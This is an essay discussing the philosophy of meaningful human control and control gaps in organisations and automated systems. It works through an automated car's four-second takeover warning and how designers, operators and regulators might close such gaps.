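Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extend meaningful human control to organisations, which can be out of control even though they are made up of people. An organisation's decision procedure can produce a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose three directors agree that a factory should reopen only if doing so is safe, legal and profitable, but each doubts that a different one of these conditions is met. If they vote on each condition separately, all three pass by two votes to one, and the factory reopens although every director thinks it should stay closed.

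Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe an organisation as a structure of roles that people occupy. The structure as a whole can respond to moral reasons, or behave as if it did, only if the roles fit together. When they do not, information may never reach the person who needs it, or a project may collapse because people fail to cooperate. A company that has grown quickly may have a control gap because its management structure is out of date. Its employees may then make mistakes because they are under pressure or lack supplies, and they are excused because of the bad management. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that if enablers are to blame and operators are not, this is a sign, though not proof, of a control gap in the organisation.

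They propose that aligning the roles better would improve meaningful human control. The best illustration is probably a case from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in which programmers understood a weapon's limits and commanders took responsibility for its use, but nobody did both. If the programmers had a duty to inform the commanders, and the commanders a duty to learn from them, one person could have the understanding that tracing requires.

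Alignment does not always help. The three directors may have clear roles and all the information they need, but they lack an opportunity to consider the decision as a whole, and someone would have to give them one. Well-aligned roles might also enable a company to pollute a river more efficiently. Better alignment seems to increase moral control only if it enables people to notice moral reasons and gives them the authority to act on them.

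*Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on AI development that Veluwenkamp co-wrote, already included social and institutional practices, as well as the machine, within the scope of such control. But there the institutions are part of a machine's surroundings, whereas in the 2024 work the organisation is itself the agent that people need to control.

### How the borrowed idea differs from the original

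The change of purpose is smaller than it first appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to prevent responsibility gaps, but they were also responding to the fear that autonomous weapons would lead to more wrongs and crimes in war. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks keep this concern about harm but drop the one about unassignable blame, which changes the test of success. An account meant to preserve responsibility succeeds if the right people are responsible for what the system does, while one meant to close control gaps succeeds only if the system poses an acceptable risk. The second kind of account could therefore fail even when everyone knows whom to blame.

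The two accounts also differ over who exercises control. The original framework includes designers and legislators if the machine tracks their reasons, and, as *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains, they need not intervene directly in what it does. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks attribute meaningful human control to *operators* and mention enablers only when discussing tracing. By their definition, a fully autonomous machine has no operators, so this remedy, as they explain it, does not apply to such a machine.

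Their more general description of the remedy, enabling an artificial agent to emulate moral control better, has no such limit. It covers an engineer who teaches a car to recognise tricycles. So they could readily adopt the wider notion, and they may need it if machines come to rely less on operators. But the narrower notion captures a real difference between operators and engineers. The drone's operator can respond to something that nobody foresaw, while an engineer who is no longer present can respond to it only through what she has already built into the machine.

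A system could satisfy both conditions and still have a control gap if the tracking condition is not demanding enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the reliability threshold to be set for each purpose. If designers base it on what risk is morally acceptable, a system that meets it will not pose too much risk by failing to respond to reasons. If they base it on what current sensors can achieve, the delivery drone might meet it, and its actions might trace back to a well-informed operator, but it could still land on people too often. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that better emulation of moral control can close a gap, but the improved system may still pose too much risk, so somebody has to estimate the remaining risk separately.

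### What is tracing for?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have good reason to keep the tracing condition even if there are no responsibility gaps for it to prevent. Their claim about indirect blame is a claim about tracing, since they trace an operator's excuse back to the enabler who caused the problem, much as others trace a drunk driver's accident back to his decision to drink. They need such connections to show that the supposed responsibility gaps do not exist.

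But tracing as a design requirement is also forward-looking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven saw a responsibility gap in the case of the programmers and the badly trained commanders. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could say that there is no such gap, because whoever should have trained the commanders is indirectly to blame. There is still a control gap if the commanders' ignorance makes the weapon too dangerous. The failure of tracing then indicates that nobody is in a position to prevent the harm.

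Tracing can also help us identify who is to blame, a problem that the 2024 article mostly leaves aside. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes to replace it with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. He introduces the second concept, *control misalignment*, in the hope of helping to ensure that control is distributed correctly. This suggests that a control misalignment, unlike a control gap, may concern who has control as well as how much control there is. If a manufacturer can stop a fleet of cars remotely but the police at the scene cannot, the cars might be safe enough on the whole, but the wrong people might still have control.

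The revision makes the denial of responsibility gaps less dramatic, because it still recognises much of what troubled people about opaque algorithms and large teams, but as a problem about knowledge. It also answers part of a complaint by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. They had criticised "deflationism", the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem, and treated blame as only one of four kinds of responsibility at stake. A citizen treated badly because of a public agency's algorithm may want an explanation even if nobody deserves blame, and tracing could lead her to an official who can give one.

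### What victims need

People who have suffered harm may need still more. Andrew Rebera argues in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) that victims make sense of the harm partly by keeping or withdrawing reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, as they learn more about the other party's actions, motives and character. Artificial agents can disrupt this process. The victim then cannot make sense of the original harm, which is itself a second, "hermeneutic" harm. This can happen whether or not responsibility gaps are real.

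If the sober driver injures a cyclist, he may resent her until he learns that the sun was in her eyes, and she can visit him, explain and say how sorry she is. If a self-driving car injures him, he may not know whether it makes sense to resent the car. If he learns that its risk was within acceptable limits, he will know that nobody wronged him, but he will have nobody to forgive. Better explanations of the car's decision might not be enough either. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, argue that hermeneutic harm would persist even if researchers solved every problem of opacity.

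This limits what closing control gaps can achieve, since even a machine with an acceptable level of risk will sometimes injure someone. It does not count against the definition of a control gap, which concerns the risk a machine poses and applies before there are any victims. Tracing might also help the cyclist a little, if the person it identifies is willing to meet him and answer his questions. But she may be an engineer who did nothing wrong, and it is not obvious that talking to her would give him what he could get from the sober driver.

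## What would closing a control gap require of designers, operators and institutions?

A car that steers, brakes and keeps its distance by itself on the motorway might sound an alarm and hand control to the driver four seconds before it reaches something it cannot handle, such as a lane closed for roadworks. Suppose its drivers need ten seconds to look up, work out what is happening and take over. At 100 km/h the car covers about 111 metres in four seconds and 278 metres in ten, so if nothing stopped it, it would be 167 metres into the roadworks before the driver was ready.

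### The duty of moral control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that there is a duty to make sure that control gaps do not exist, which they call the duty of moral control. They argue that it is wrong to leave these gaps open because they expose people to unacceptable risks and tend to lead to accidents for which someone is to blame. Moral agents have this duty with regard to themselves. For an artificial agent, the duty falls on its enablers, and also on the agent itself if it is a moral agent, as an organisation may be.

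The duty is second-order because it concerns other duties. A driver has a first-order obligation to avoid hitting people repairing the road, and a second-order obligation to make sure she will be able to avoid them, for instance by sleeping before a long trip. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks took the idea from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who argued that anyone with an obligation should make sure they can fulfil it. They also compare it to van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility, which he based on earlier work by Goodin.

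The pilot's duty to check his collision-avoidance system before take-off is of this kind. He may have to override the system if the pilot of another plane is obviously overriding hers, and in the air it is too late to find out that he can't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers are also obliged not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

The pilot looks after his own ability to do his duty, whereas an engineer has to look after the abilities of a machine and its users. This difference causes a problem for how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks state the duty. They write that a machine with too little moral control is prone to violate its own first-order obligations. But they also hold that only moral agents can bear moral responsibilities, and they assume that present machines are not moral agents. It follows that the car has no obligation to spare the road workers. It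 would be better to say that enablers must ensure that the car and its driver together behave as someone with that obligation should.

Several groups share the duty. Designers, engineers and manufacturers determine what the car can do, regulators decide whether and where people may use it, and governments build the roads. Each group might assume that another has dealt with the problem. For example, the engineers might think a regulator would have objected to four seconds, while the regulator relied on the manufacturer's tests.

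### What goes wrong in four seconds

The car tracks one relevant fact, that the lane is closed. But neither the car nor the driver acts in time on the reason not to enter it, which is that people are working there. The car also doesn't track whether the driver is paying attention, so it would give the same four-second warning to someone watching the road and to someone reading a newspaper.

The driver does not satisfy the tracing condition because she cannot respond in time, even though she is present and may know that others will hold her responsible. The original condition requires only one suitable person among those who design or use the system, so an engineer who knew both figures and accepted responsibility for them might satisfy it while the road workers remained in danger. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks require more because they want *operators* to be able to improve what the machine does.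 If nobody at the manufacturer had ever compared the two figures, tracing could fail under both versions of the condition.

Suppose the car has been on sale for a year and, by luck, every alarm has come on an empty stretch of road. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the control gap in such a case latent. The enablers are, in principle, already directly to blame for failing in their duty. If the car then injures a road worker, they are also indirectly to blame for the injury, and the driver has an excuse because she could not have closed the gap herself. An enabler may also have an excuse, for example if she relied in good faith on a colleague's faulty measurements. The driver might lose her excuse if she was asleep, since a ten-second warning would not have helped her either.

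The manufacturer cannot shift the blame by writing in the manual that the driver is responsible at all times. That would make the driver what TU Delft calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

### Four ways to close the gap

Enablers can close a control gap by increasing the agent's moral control or by reducing how much the agent needs. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe two ways of doing each.

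The most ambitious way to close the gap is to make the car a moral agent that recognises for itself why the road workers matter. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume that present machines cannot respond to moral reasons, which would rule this out. The philosopher Christian List proposed that society should allow autonomous machines in high-stakes settings only if they, "or at least their legal representatives", can be held responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a legal representative may settle who answers for an accident but does nothing about the lack of control. Appointing one for every car would not give the driver six more seconds. But they think that organisations can be moral agents, so if test drivers' complaints about the alarm never reached the engineers, the manufacturer's own moral control would need repair.

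The second way to close the control gap is to establish meaningful human control. The driver needs at least ten seconds to respond, so the car needs sensors or maps that reveal the roadworks from 278 metres away. Alternatively, a camera could monitor the driver and keep her attentive enough to respond in four seconds.

Safety engineering reduces the risk with proactive barriers, which prevent an accident, and reactive barriers, which limit the damage. As a proactive barrier, the car could start braking when the alarm sounds. Stopping from 100 km/h within 111 metres would require a deceleration of about 3.5 m/s², which ordinary brakes can manage on a dry road. But braking could endanger the people behind. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, report that other drivers regularly rear-ended Google's early self-driving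 cars that had stopped or were barely moving. Reactive barriers include airbags and an automatic call to the emergency services.

The remaining way, social control, changes the conditions of use. If the alarm comes so late because the sensors reach only 111 metres ahead, a speed limit of 40 km/h would mean the car takes ten seconds to cover that distance. A regulator could therefore close the gap by allowing the system only in slow traffic, without changing the car's sensors.

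Real rules combine these methods. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, originally allowed them to operate only up to 60 km/h, on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. Regulators later relaxed the speed restriction in return for a better barrier. Since 2022 the regulation has allowed up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes while carrying out an emergency manoeuvre to reduce risk.

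### What drivers need from designers

Designers have to make the car responsive to the right things and intelligible to its user. *Meaningful human control* proposes four properties. Designers should specify the situations in which the system may operate, including the moral and technical limits on its use. People and machines should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. People should have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Explicit links, such as a log of design decisions, should connect what the machine does to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

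The third property has a simple form:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should bear responsibility for a task without the authority to perform it, or have authority over it without the ability. The driver of the four-second car has responsibility and authority, since she may take the wheel whenever she likes. She lacks the ability, so another override button would not help her. The log would record who chose four seconds and on what evidence. By the paper's own account, this may be a stricter form of tracing than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed.

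Even ten seconds may be too few. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which takeover times ranged from two to 26 seconds, so if ten is only the average, many drivers will still be late. They recommend a safety buffer, such as extra transition time or a request for driver confirmation. A car that kept control until the driver confirmed she was ready would not have to rely on an average, but it would need a safe way to proceed if she never confirmed.

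Better automation can also make drivers less ready to take over. Calvert and colleagues report that Waymo's test drivers had to take over about once every 5,000 miles in 2016, while Uber's had to do so about once a mile in March 2017. Such frequent takeovers gave Uber's drivers every reason to watch the road. Staying alert and grasping a situation quickly are much harder after thousands of uneventful miles. Seafarers who supervise systems that hold a ship in position described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". An engineer who halves the number of alarms should therefore measure takeover times again.

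Operators have to understand the system. *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, describes drivers who brake too late because they wrongly believe that the car is keeping its distance from the vehicle in front. It recommends that a driver's trust should match what the car can actually do. Sometimes operators have no chance to learn what a system does. Calvert and colleagues discuss the Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which 346 people died. The pilots did not know that a new automatic control system had been installed, so they could not check it.

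An attentive and well-trained operator may still be unable to tell when the machine is wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore suggest that designers supply "defeaters", a term from the theory of knowledge for information that undermines a belief. An undercutting defeater indicates that the system is unreliable in this case, and a rebutting defeater is independent evidence that its output is wrong. They apply the idea to an algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to classify risks. In the car, a warning that low sun was dazzling the camera would be an undercutting defeater. If the car's display showed the lane as open, a message from the road authority that it was closed would be a rebutting defeater.

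In *Design for operator contestability* (2025), the same two philosophers argue that designers have a duty to enable operators to challenge a system's decisions in this way. Operators also need the authority and the mental capacity to act on a defeater. The paper supports this with argument and case studies, so how many more errors operators would catch remains an empirical question. Much also depends on how much time the operator has. A tax official can spend an afternoon on a doubtful file, but in the car a defeater is useful only if it arrives well before the alarm.

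### Tests, rules and roads

Manufacturers should measure how long drivers take to regain control under realistic conditions, including after hours of boredom, and regulators should make sure they do. In a 2020 presentation on driver-assistance systems, Ellen Berends pointed out that manufacturers had no obligation to learn from accidents, that oversight was not set up for changes during a car's lifetime, and that the driving test did not cover such systems. Any of these omissions could leave the control gap open. The manufacturer could hear of near misses and do nothing, a software update could shorten the warning drivers get, and a new owner might never have practised taking over.

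Regulators could also use a method that Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes in a review of applied work. The method evaluates how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control, and combines the results in a score. The driver of the four-second car should be rated poorly, so regulators could find this weakness in control before anyone was hurt. But a good score would show only that people were in a position to exercise control, not how often the car would still hit someone.

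Evidence about the effects of such measures comes mostly from comparing kinds of transport. In 2018 there were 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities, and Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident on them caused primarily by a failure of the automation. Barriers keep other traffic and people off the tracks, many platforms have doors that protect waiting passengers, and staff in control rooms monitor the trains continuously. Unmanned aircraft, by contrast, had about a hundred times the accident rate of piloted general aircraft, mainly because of poorly designed controls and interfaces.

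These comparisons suggest that sheltered surroundings and good design matter a great deal. But metros and drones differ in so many ways that we cannot tell how much each measure contributes. Road authorities can copy some of what metros do, for example by building separate lanes, but they could hardly do this on every road.

### How safe is safe enough?

Each of these measures can reduce the risk, but someone has to decide when it is low enough. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024) criticised the control-gap view because they took it to imply that a machine is admissible once it makes fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that they are not committed to this, since the standard for machines may well be higher. We might forgive flaws that are part of the human condition, but not comparable flaws in a machine that need not have them.

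Their example of the drunk driver also supports the reply. They say that the risk he poses is unacceptable, yet the average for human driving includes his accidents. A self-driving car that did slightly better than this average could still be more dangerous than a sober, rested driver. *Is it safe for self-driving cars to hit the road yet?* (2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, quotes Mikael Ljung Aust of Volvo, who would aim for a car that drives better than humans do on a "good day". This standard is stricter but hard to apply, because accident statistics do not record whether a driver was having a good day.

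Even comparing automated cars with the average human driver can be difficult. Calvert and colleagues report that Google's cars had three accidents reportable to the police in about 2.2 million kilometres up to the end of 2015. That is 1.36 per million kilometres, about a third of the rate for human drivers in the same area. But with only three accidents, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3 to 4 per million kilometres, which reaches nearly to the human rate. Test drivers were also supervising the cars, so the figure describes the car and its operator together.

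Veluwenkamp and Hindriks refer to the risk level "deemed to be morally acceptable for that type of agent", but do not say who should decide this level or how. One consideration is how easily the manufacturer could reduce the risk. If a longer warning would cost a few euros per car, a four-second warning is hard to defend even if the car already does better than most drivers. Another is that the road workers bear some of the risk while the driver gets the free time.

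A strict standard has drawbacks too. Suppose that human drivers cause ten deaths per billion kilometres, a new system would cause eight, and regulators insist on five. For every billion kilometres that people drive themselves while waiting for a better system, two more people die than if regulators had approved the first one. Regulators can take these deaths into account under the control-gap view, but the view doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

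Perhaps the public should have more say in how control gaps are closed. Vos (2025), in *Autonomous systems should be fairer and more democratic*, reports that Veluwenkamp worries about a lack of democratic control over autonomous systems and hopes to address it with a rating model. A rating could make the choice of a standard more visible, but someone would still have to decide which rating was good enough.

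### When nobody is at the wheel

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe meaningful human control as depending on operators. In 2024 they wrote that "few if any machines possess full autonomy". Driverless metros seem to be an exception, and driverless taxis now carry passengers on public roads. But the metros' control-room staff count as operators if they contribute directly to what the trains do.

So the claim may still be right, but it is less reassuring if each operator has many vehicles to look after. Suppose every car needs three minutes of help an hour. An operator in charge of twenty cars would be busy the whole hour, and whenever two cars needed help at once, one would have to wait. A remote operator could also do little for a car that gave only four seconds' warning.

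People are also delegating longer tasks to software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and has grown rapidly since. It does not measure how long an AI agent works without supervision, and the tasks mostly involve software. Still, a model that fails at half of such tasks often needs correction, and someone who hands over a day's work at once has fewer chances to correct it than someone who hands over ten minutes' work.

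With fewer operators, more of the duty of moral control falls on enablers. A driverless version of the car would need no alarm, but it would have to deal with the roadworks by itself, stop safely, or stay off roads where it might encounter them. Reactive barriers would also become more important. Calvert and colleagues describe a 2017 review in which Wróbel and colleagues considered what would have happened in 100 shipping accidents if the ships had been autonomous. Ships would probably have run aground less often, but groundings and fires would have had worse consequences because no crew would have been on board to deal with them.
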